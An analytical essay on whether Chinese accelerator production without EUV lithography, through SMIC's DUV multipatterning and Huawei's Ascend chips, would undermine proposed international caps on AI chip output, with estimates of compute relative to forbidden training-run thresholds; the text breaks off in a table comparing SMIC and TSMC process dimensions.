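# Whether Chinese Chipmaking Without EUV Would Undermine a Global Cap on AI Chip Production

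## Chips, lithography and what a fabrication cap would control

A fabrication cap is an agreed limit on the world's annual production of AI accelerators, measured by their number or their total computing power. Accelerators are the packaged chips that companies use to train and run large AI models; Nvidia's are the best known. Researchers who want governments to be able to slow or stop AI development have proposed such caps because very few firms can make accelerators, so an agreement among a handful of states might limit production worldwide. The main reason to doubt this is that China makes its own accelerators, using older machines than those used for Nvidia's chips, and could keep making them whatever other countries agreed. Whether it could make enough to undermine a cap depends on the details of manufacturing.

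### From wafer to server

Nvidia designed the B300, a 2025 accelerator, but owns no factory. It sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which is a company that makes chips for other firms. A TSMC fab (a chip factory) starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. To build one layer of circuitry, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the film, and other machines etch away or deposit material following that pattern. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers. Chipmaking can take more than a thousand process steps, and some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). One missing input can stop production.

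A fab produces wafers covered in identical rectangles of circuitry, which a saw separates into dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. A fab with half the yield needs twice the wafers for the same output. The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers that enter production each month. Engineers group manufacturing processes into generations called process nodes, with names such as 7 nm or 5 nm that once referred to a real dimension on the chip but no longer do. The B300's two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, are made on a version of TSMC's 5 nm node. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, from the computing hardware research group Epoch AI, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication.

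A logic die can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed right beside the logic die. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of leading accelerators by the end of 2025.

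Joining the logic dies and HBM stacks is a separate manufacturing step. In the method TSMC calls CoWoS, they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very dense wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. TSMC does most of this work too. Once the accelerators have been tested, other manufacturers mount them in servers. The logic dies leave the fab roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and are packaged about 8 weeks before it ships.

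Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3–5 nm logic wafers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took the rest of the wafers. That 12% is about 400,000 wafers a year, or 33,000 a month. A cap on advanced wafers would therefore also limit phones. To avoid that, a cap would have to count accelerators or limit the memory and packaging that few others buy. A state with a large phone-chip industry would then keep substantial wafer capacity that it could later switch to accelerators.

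### DUV and EUV light

Lithography gets the most attention in arguments about China because a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines. Machines that use shorter wavelengths of light can print finer patterns. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines project 193-nanometre laser light through lenses and then a film of water, a technique called immersion lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which is much harder to produce and handle. In the light source ASML describes in *Light and lasers*, one laser pulse flattens a falling droplet of molten tin and a stronger pulse vaporises it into a glowing plasma, 50,000 times a second. Most materials, including lenses, absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum.

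A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a machine can print:

$$\text{smallest feature} = k_1 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{NA}}$$

Here NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can gather, and k₁ covers everything else about the process. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* lists an NA of 1.35 for its best DUV machines, 0.33 for standard EUV machines and 0.55 for the newest EUV machines. Wavelength divided by NA is about 143 nanometres for DUV and 41 for standard EUV. With realistic values of k₁, the smallest features are 38 and 13 nanometres, the resolutions that ASML quotes. This difference is about threefold, much smaller than the fourteenfold difference in wavelength, because DUV optics have a higher NA.

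Chipmakers with EUV machines use them for a chip's most intricate layers and print the others with DUV, as ASML explains in *EUV lithography systems*. A fab without EUV can still make those intricate layers by multipatterning, which builds one fine layer from several exposures or from extra deposition and etching steps.

### Who has proposed a cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban large AI training runs and move any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip,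 and sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A cap is only one part of Article VI of the draft, which covers production. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility, and they would monitor HBM and logic fabs as well as testing, packaging and assembly. Under paragraph 2, the harshest clause, a plant where tracking and monitoring "is not feasible or implemented" would have to stop making AI chips until the agreement's technical body declared the monitoring acceptable. Paragraph 7 contains the cap provision, under which the Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips".

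Article VI of the draft allows a limit on chipmaking but does not require one, and it sets no number. The stated purpose of a limit is to keep states from building up excess chipmaking capacity that could enable a rapid breakout, which the draft defines as one party's attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Such an attempt would probably involve a rapid rise in unmonitored chip production or use after the state had left or broken the agreement. The limit is meant to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but not for stockpiles that a departing state could use immediately. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. A limit would therefore need China's consent, and it would apply to Chinese fabs as well as everyone else's.

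Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, but sales of the machines that make them would need the Executive Council's consensus. Their reason is that chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while a fab can keep producing for many. They worry that a country could join, build up an AI chip industry and then withdraw.

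*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a quota system. States or blocs would divide an agreed total among their own chipmakers, who would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. The system is modelled on OPEC's coordination of oil output and the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could be fined, lose its licence, or be blacklisted from buying lithography tools and design software. The paper's examples of quota-setting members are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China is not among them, which is a weakness because the blacklist would have least effect on a producer that already does without the best foreign tools.

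A cap could also be set at zero. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) sketch a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause on making new AI computing hardware. They argue that rival states could check it easily by confirming that the fabs had stopped, without looking inside data centres or counting chips. They rate the technical readiness of verifying a fab shutdown, using satellite images and electricity monitoring, as "high", but rate inspecting a working fab to confirm that it stays under a maximum as only "medium". That seems right, and it means that a positive cap, though more palatable, is harder to police. However, the moratorium's ease of verification depends on banning "cutting-edge" chips, and a Chinese accelerator from an older node might not count as cutting-edge while still adding to the world's AI computing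 power.

Few people who want binding AI agreements propose production caps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals and found caps in only two, the MIRI draft and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Six of the eight include some form of production tracking. Tracking depends on much the same facts about the industry as a cap does, so doubts about Chinese production also apply to the tracking proposals that have no cap.

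### Why supporters think a cap could hold, and the objection

The argument that a cap could be enforced depends on chokepoints, which are inputs supplied by so few firms or countries that withholding them stops or slows production elsewhere. EUV machines come from one company, HBM from three, and most advanced logic from one foundry. Scher and colleagues write that probably only two or three plants support the TSMC node used for most AI chips. With so few sites, inspectors could count their output. If counting failed, governments could shut production down. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the worst case but still consider it workable.

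A second supply chain would also be hard to build. ASML spent more than €6 billion and 17 years developing EUV, and Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett also judges new production considerably easier to track than chips that have already been sold and dispersed. But he adds that tracking would become substantially harder if the supply chain became more diffuse, and that this change would be difficult to reverse.

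That condition looks weakest in China. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips with DUV machines alone. Huawei designs Ascend accelerators, CXMT makes memory and is trying to make HBM, and toolmakers including Naura, AMEC and SMEE sell equipment for etching, deposition and lithography. None of these firms matches the foreign leader in its field, but they don't need to in order to produce accelerators in quantity outside an agreement, if the buyer is willing to use more chips and electricity for the same work.

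The market shares that supporters cite are weaker evidence than they appear. TSMC's 90% reflects where customers buy when they are free to buy from TSMC, not what China could make if it had no alternative. Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that nobody could build a frontier fab in secret, but SMIC's fabs are not secret, and a state that refuses to sign has no need to hide them. Scher and colleagues partly concede this by mentioning China's "emerging domestic supply chain" as a caveat, but conclude that monitoring existing production still seems feasible.

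That conclusion is reasonable if China takes part, since SMIC's fabs would give inspectors only a few more sites to cover. But if China is a holdout state, one that stays outside the agreement or leaves it, the cap would not limit its chip production. Other governments could not inspect its fabs and could only withhold inputs. How well that works depends on which foreign inputs China still needs, how many accelerators it could finish without them, and how quickly it could replace them.

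### The controls already in force

Governments that wanted to withhold inputs would not be starting from nothing. The United States and its allies have restricted China's access to chips and chipmaking tools for years, in roughly this order:

- **2019:** The Dutch government, under American pressure, let ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse. Chinese chipmakers still cannot buy one.
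- **7 October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment, software and technology for making them. It also limited what American companies and citizens may do to help Chinese fabs. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), called the result an effective embargo.
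- **2023:** The Dutch government announced restrictions of its own on chipmaking machines, which it later expanded. In October the United States updated its 2022 rules to close loopholes, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, recounts in *Where the Chips Fall*.
- **2 December 2024:** The United States added HBM to the controls, along with 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, according to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine. Exporters had until 31 December to comply with most of the provisions.

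These measures restrict what China may buy but, unlike a cap, do not limit how much China or anyone else may make. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says China can still obtain, among other things, older-node technology, materials, some equipment and computing power rented from third parties. Chinese customers still took 41% of ASML's systems by unit in 2024 and 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would also cover the sale and servicing of immersion DUV machines, but the Dutch government opposes it, as Ma (2026) reports in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

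## Deciding how much production outside a cap would undermine it

The amount of Chinese production that would undermine a cap depends on the cap's purpose. Chips that add little to the world's total computing power could still be far more than enough to train a forbidden model.

At least three tests are possible. The relative test divides the holdout's yearly output by that of the capped states. It suits a cap meant to slow the worldwide growth of computing power or to preserve a balance between countries. The absolute test compares the holdout's output with the computing power needed for a training run that the agreement forbids. It suits a cap meant to keep a certain kind of model from existing anywhere, which is MIRI's aim. The growth test is whether and when the holdout's output will overtake that of the capped states. It matters most for a cap that has to last, because governments are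 unlikely to keep restraining their own industries once a rival outproduces them. China's 2026 output looks small relative to that of the capped states but more than sufficient for a forbidden training run.

### Output relative to the capped states

Epoch AI estimates from Huawei's memory supplies that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 0.88 million H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million accelerators, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

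These figures describe a market in which Nvidia sells as many accelerators as it can get made. A cap would cut Nvidia's output and leave a holdout's alone, so the holdout's share would rise even if it made no extra chips:

$$\text{share under the cap} = \frac{\text{share without a cap}}{\text{fraction of output that the cap permits}}$$

| Nvidia's permitted output | H100-equivalents a year | Huawei's 2026 output as a share of it |
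|---|---|---|
| No cap | 23 million | 3.8% |
| Half | 11.5 million | 7.7% |
| A quarter | 5.75 million | 15% |
| A tenth | 2.3 million | 38% |
| One twenty-sixth | 0.88 million | 100% |

Chinese production outside a cap would matter more if the cap were stricter, because it would make up a larger share of the world's new AI chips. If every other country stopped making them, China would make all of them. China's share of an uncapped market is therefore poor evidence that its production is too small to matter.

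A cap would also limit companies other than Nvidia, and including them lowers these percentages. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If we crudely assume that the other buyers get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, total output outside China is about 44 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing production, so the national total would be about 1.1 million. China's output would then be 2.5% of everyone else's without a cap, and 25% if everyone else had to cut production to a tenth. That is lower than 38%, but still far too much to ignore.

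How much outside production matters also depends on the unit the cap uses. If the cap counted accelerators instead of computing power, and allowed Nvidia a tenth of its 5.9 million, Huawei would make about two and a half times as many as Nvidia. Nvidia would also have a reason to put more computing power into each one. Rated arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure too, because running a model often depends more on how fast memory can supply data. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's 2026 output, counting only accelerators with Chinese-made HBM, is about 0.5% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed but 1.4% by memory bandwidth. A cap meant to limit the widespread use of AI as well as training should probably take account of both.

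Much of Huawei's 2026 output also depends on foreign memory that it may not be able to buy again. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 export controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million accelerators use Chinese HBM, equivalent to roughly 120,000 H100s, or 5% of Nvidia's output under the one-tenth cap.

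China could make more than that 5% without foreign memory. Another 750,000 of Huawei's accelerators, the Ascend 950PR model, use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms could supply in quantity. They have the same logic dies as the version with HBM, so they add about 380,000 H100-equivalents. This brings the total to about 500,000, or 22% of Nvidia's capped output. The slower memory limits their uses, but they would count in full toward a cap measured in H100-equivalents.

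### Enough computing power for a forbidden run

Scher and colleagues reject the relative test for their purpose. In answering the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones, they write that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten base their classification of enforcement measures on the same principle, that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control. If one forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, it would be no less dangerous because the chips used to train it were only 4% of the world's output.

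The MIRI draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, the calculations a computer performs during training, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10²³, because developers have openly released many models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because it is below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, and because it leaves a buffer in case algorithms improve. The 10²⁴ limit is also slightly below the scale of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

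The limit of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored clusters follows from these numbers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their rated speed and using 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 16-bit, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore train small models unmonitored, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for 55,000 clusters of that size.

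The same calculation works for a national chip supply:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{operations in the run}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{rated speed} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

The draft gives an H100's rated speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A reasonable assumption is that a training run on a well-run cluster of Nvidia chips achieves 40% of the rated speed, a fraction called utilisation. One million H100-equivalents would then perform about 4 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days. The 120,000 H100-equivalents that use Chinese HBM would take about 24 days to complete the same run, and about six hours to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit.

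Other proposals set higher limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ operations. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both set the ban at 10²⁷ and require licences from 10²⁵. With the assumptions above, a run lasting 100 days would need the following:

| Operations in the run | Proposals that ban anything larger | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
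|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 0.3% |
| 10²⁶ | None of these | 29,000 | 3% |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | 33% |

The size of Chinese production makes much difference only at 10²⁷ operations. The accelerators with Chinese HBM would need about eight months to perform that many, even if they were used for nothing else.

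A run of 10²⁶ operations is worth including because the American AI developer Anthropic recently disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which has made training compute a poor guide to what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

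In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models having used more, and considered a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. Nesov is right about the wording, but even a threefold increase would leave the cap undermined, because the 120,000 H100-equivalents would perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 73 days.

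The larger problem with these sums is that they treat a year's chips as one perfectly organised computer. Epoch AI describes several reasons why Huawei's would fall short:

- **Networking.** Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips, and they sit idle while they wait for data from each other. Huawei's next large system will connect 8,192 chips, but they can't all communicate at full speed at once. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need about seven such systems.
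- **Software.** Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.
- **Memory.** The Ascend 950PR, which supplies over 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026, is designed for processing the text a user submits to a finished model. Its slow memory makes it a poor choice for training.

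Chips also break down during long training runs, and a developer uses many of them for experiments before the final run. Chinese companies would want most of the supply to serve customers.

Even if only a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output went to one run, and utilisation was 20% instead of 40%, the run would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 67 days. If Huawei had only the accelerators with Chinese HBM, it would take 16 months, which is long enough to be a real obstacle. But those same chips would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in five days. The DeepSeek failure is the best reason for doubt, since these estimates don't hold if the run keeps crashing. However, it was one company's attempt, and a government that had decided to train a forbidden model could spend years fixing the software.

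The number of chips needed is also likely to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability have fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 29,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 1,100 in three years. The MIRI draft would restrict research in order to slow this trend, but the restrictions would not bind a holdout.

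### When the holdout would overtake

A holdout might be far behind when a cap begins and still outproduce the capped states a few years later. If the cap stays fixed at C and the holdout's output starts at H and multiplies by g every year, the holdout draws level after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/H)}{\ln g} \text{ years.}$$

A holdout that starts by producing 120,000 H100-equivalents and doubles its output every year would match the one-tenth cap of 2.3 million after 4.3 years. If Nvidia's output were instead frozen at 23 million, this would take 7.6 years. The stricter cap therefore shortens the capped states' lead by 3.3 years, assuming the holdout grows at the same rate in both cases. If the one-tenth cap rose by 20% a year, the holdout would need 5.8 years to match it instead of 4.3.

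Huawei's full 2026 output of 0.88 million is a bad starting point for a growth rate because it includes the foreign stockpile. Starting the calculation there would give only 1.4 years, but Chinese production could fall before it rises.

Without a cap, Nvidia's output would grow too. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia makes about 200 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone, and about 100 times as much in 2028. If that ratio kept halving every two years, Huawei would need another 13 years after 2028 to catch up. Under a fixed cap, it would need much less time. Epoch AI forecasts about 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028, which is still below the capped output of 2.3 million, but its optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12–18 million. In that scenario, Huawei would pass the capped output in 2029 or 2030.

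These dates depend heavily on forecasts of Chinese memory production and are not predictions of when a treaty would fail. Passing Nvidia in rated speed would not mean matching it in useful work, for the reasons already given. The capped states could also raise their limit if they expected to be overtaken, which would keep them ahead but give up the slowdown they had agreed to. A cap that depends on its members staying ahead of a holdout therefore needs a plan for when they lose that lead.

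### Chips already made

A production cap leaves existing accelerators in place. This initially favours the capped states in the balance of power, since Nvidia's output in 2026 equals ten years of production under the one-tenth cap. Suppose the cap started in 2027, Huawei's output stayed at 0.88 million chips a year, and no chips wore out. After five years of the cap, Huawei's chips made since the start of 2026 would have 15% of the computing power of Nvidia's from the same period, compared with the 38% in the table. In practice, the figure would move towards 38% as the chips from 2026 wore out.

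Existing chips could allow a holdout to perform a forbidden run from the first day of a cap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of them to a company, and it attributed 1.12 million of those to China. A holdout with anything like that many chips could exceed 10²⁴ operations without making any more. Withholding inputs could still limit how many large runs it performed and force it to rely on ageing hardware, but limiting production alone could not keep it below the MIRI draft's threshold. That would require inspectors to find and monitor the existing chips, which a holdout would not allow.

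### Party, holdout or withdrawing state

If China joined the agreement, the cap would cover its declared fabs, so their output would not count as production outside it. The relative figures would instead matter for bargaining over quotas. China would be unlikely to accept a share of only a few percent based on its 2026 output, and under the MIRI draft it could veto any limit it disliked.

A party that cheated would probably hide chips rather than fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not fully rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in three days or 10²⁶ in about ten months. This is a serious weakness in any agreement with limits that low, but it has little to do with whether China can make chips without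 EUV.

If China stayed out of the agreement, it could use all the chips it made as it liked, and all three tests would apply in full. The agreement would also be very different from the one MIRI drafted, which depends on China as a founding member. It would be closer to an export-control alliance whose members also capped their own production. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Since then, the case for a unilateral cap has depended even more on withholding inputs from China, because a cap on allied production does not by itself slow Chinese developers.

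A state that joined and later withdrew would leave with whatever chips and fabs it had. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the agreement's governing bodies could act to ensure that the state did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and the state would have to cooperate. That might work for a government with an ordinary grievance, but one that wanted to break out could seize the monitored chips on its territory. In twelve months, 880,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could perform about 10²⁸ operations, ten thousand times the draft's limit.

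The quota that persuaded China to join would therefore also determine how much it could do after leaving. Scher and colleagues accept some of this risk by letting existing chips keep running under supervision, so that people can go on using current AI models. They write that if the world instead decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. Under their plan, a production cap does little to lengthen breakout time in its first years and starts to help only as the old chips wear out and members replace fewer of them.

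## Checking what SMIC can print without EUV

The ban on EUV machines has not stopped SMIC from making 7 nm-class chips, but it can still limit how much computing power SMIC gets from each wafer and raise the cost of that computing power. Outsiders can check what SMIC can print better than they can check most claims about Chinese industry, because they can buy a Huawei phone, cut open its processor and measure the circuitry under an electron microscope.

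### The limit on a single exposure

The pitch of a layer of fine parallel lines is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. For such lines, the smallest feature in the Rayleigh criterion is the half-pitch, so one exposure can't print a half-pitch finer than k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k₁. The lines on a mask, the plate that carries a layer's pattern, split the light into several beams, and finer lines send the beams out at wider angles. The lens has to collect at least two beams to form an image of the lines. If the lines are so fine that printing them would require a k₁ below 0.25, the lens can collect only one beam, and the wafer receives even light with no lines. Chipmakers can approach the limit by changing the angles at which light reaches the mask, one of the techniques in ASML's *Pushing k1 further*, but they can't pass it.

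With a realistic k₁ of 0.28, a DUV immersion machine prints a half-pitch of 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm. ASML's quoted resolution of 38 nm corresponds to a pitch of 76 nm. At the same k₁ of 0.28, a standard EUV machine would print a half-pitch of 11.5 nm, or a pitch of 23 nm.

EUV does worse than this in practice. Its light arrives in fewer, more energetic photons, so random variation roughens the edges of the lines, and each photon releases electrons that blur the pattern. Chen (2024), in *Application-Specific Lithography*, puts the effective minimum pitch at 40–50 nm for a typical light-sensitive film. That looks too pessimistic as a general limit, since Chen also calculates that the EUV version of TSMC's 5 nm process has a pitch of 35 nm. Even so, chipmakers with EUV sometimes need multipatterning too.

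The finest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has a pitch of about 40 nm, roughly half the smallest pitch a single DUV exposure can print.

### Making fine lines from coarse ones

Multipatterning works because the limit applies to each exposure, not to the finished layer. In the simplest method, litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE), the fab prints every second line, etches those lines into a hard film, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines between them. Two patterns with a pitch of 76 nm combine into one with a pitch of 38 nm. A third round could reduce the pitch to about 25 nm.

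The weakness of LELE is overlay error, the misalignment between one exposure and the next. If the second pattern lands 3 nm too far to the right, every line in it sits 3 nm closer to one neighbour and 3 nm further from the other. Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this problem by using one exposure to position all the lines:

1. The fab prints coarse lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 76 nm.
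2. It deposits a thin, even film over the tops and sides of the mandrels and the gaps between them.
3. It etches straight down until the film is gone from the flat surfaces. A thin wall, called a spacer, remains on each side of every mandrel.
4. It removes the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where there was one line, and the pitch is 38 nm.

The film's thickness, which fabs can control very precisely, sets the width of the spacers. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses these spacers as a second set of mandrels and repeats the last three steps, halving the pitch again to 19 nm.

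| Method | Exposures to form the lines | Finest pitch with DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 1 | 76–80 nm |
| LELE | 2 | 38–40 nm |
| SADP | 1 | 38–40 nm |
| SAQP | 1 | 19–20 nm |

*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a process that started with DUV lines at a pitch of 90 nm and ended with silicon fins at a pitch of about 22.5 nm. Fins are the upright ridges of silicon that carry current through a transistor. The spacing between them was off by an average of half a nanometre. Their edges were harder to control, with a waviness of about 2.2 nm on fins only 7 nm wide at the top. The method can therefore reach the dimensions of advanced chips, but small errors use up much of the tolerance.

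### What the extra steps cost

The table leaves out a large part of the work. SADP and SAQP produce long, unbroken parallel lines, but a circuit needs short segments in particular places, so the fab has to use more masks to cut the lines or block parts of them. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, Chen (writing as chentfred) counts up to five masks for a single layer with a 24 nm pitch, one to form the lines and as many as four to cut them. Chen's *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning* describes a scheme that would need only three or four. For a metal layer with a 30 nm pitch, James, in the trade magazine *Semiconductor Digest*, compares a single EUV step with SAQP or triple exposure plus a couple of cut masks.

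TSMC's 5 nm process gives a rough idea of how many more masks a whole chip needs without EUV. At a 2019 conference, TSMC said that it used EUV for more than ten layers and that each replaced more than three immersion layers. It published the total number of masks only in relative units, so outside estimates differ. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* estimates 75–80 masks with EUV and at least 110 without. SemiWiki estimates 70, of which about 15 are EUV. Replacing each of those 15 with three immersion masks would bring the total to 100. Both estimates imply that a 5 nm process without EUV needs about 40% more masks.

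The extra exposures take machine time, but DUV machines partly make up for this by being faster than EUV machines. AnandTech gives 300 wafers an hour for a DUV machine and 175 for an EUV machine of that period. If a layer needs four DUV exposures, each DUV machine finishes 75 wafers an hour, so it takes about 2.3 of them to match one EUV machine. With three exposures, it takes 1.75. A fab without EUV therefore needs roughly twice as many lithography machines for its finest layers. The increase for the whole chip is smaller, because the coarser layers need only one DUV exposure with or without EUV. The fab also needs more machines for deposition, etching and inspection.

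Every extra step is another chance to ruin a die. If each of 30 additional masks spoiled 0.5% of the dies, the fab would lose 14% of its output. SMIC doesn't publish its losses, but two TSMC processes offer a close comparison. TSMC's N6 process has design rules compatible with those of its older N7 process, but uses EUV to reduce the number of mask layers. TSMC's 2019 annual report credits that reduction with better yield and shorter production cycles. TSMC was promoting N6 to customers and gave no figures for either improvement, but fewer masks should produce both.

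A longer production cycle makes a fab's engineers wait longer to see the result of each correction, so yield improves more slowly. The fab can still finish as many wafers each month if it has enough machines.

Chip designers lose some freedom too. SAQP works best for straight lines in repeating groups, and the spacers limit the available widths and gaps. This is less of a problem for memory chips, which repeat the same pattern billions of times, than for logic chips, which are less regular. In a patent application first filed in October 2024, SMIC proposes getting around the restriction by using SAQP in some zones of a layer and LELE in others, where the pitch can be looser. According to chentfred, the LELE zones would add some complexity but no extra masks.

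Intel had trouble when it tried to use SAQP in volume production of its 10 nm chips, according to Bits&Chips' *China lines up multi-patterning to bypass EUV*. It eventually got the process into production, with a metal pitch of 36 nm and no EUV.

### Inside Huawei's Kirin 9030

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until export controls cut it off in late 2020. It returned to making its own advanced phone processors in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC made on N+2, its second generation of 7 nm-class technology. The Kirin 9030, in Huawei's Mate 80 phones, uses the third generation, N+3.

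The reverse-engineering company TechInsights identified the new process, N+3, and found it meaningfully denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst, expects SMIC to have significant yield problems with N+3, mainly because of its finely spaced metal lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. This is an inference from the chip's structure, and examining a working retail chip can't show how many others SMIC discarded.

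*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives much more detail. It compares cross-sections of the Kirin 9030 with those of the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. The comparison is useful because the two processes belong to the same class, but only TSMC had access to EUV. Chips consist largely of standard cells, small blocks of transistors laid out in rows. The gate pitch, the spacing of the transistors' switching electrodes, largely determines a cell's width.

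| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest metal layer (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Pitch of the second metal layer (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
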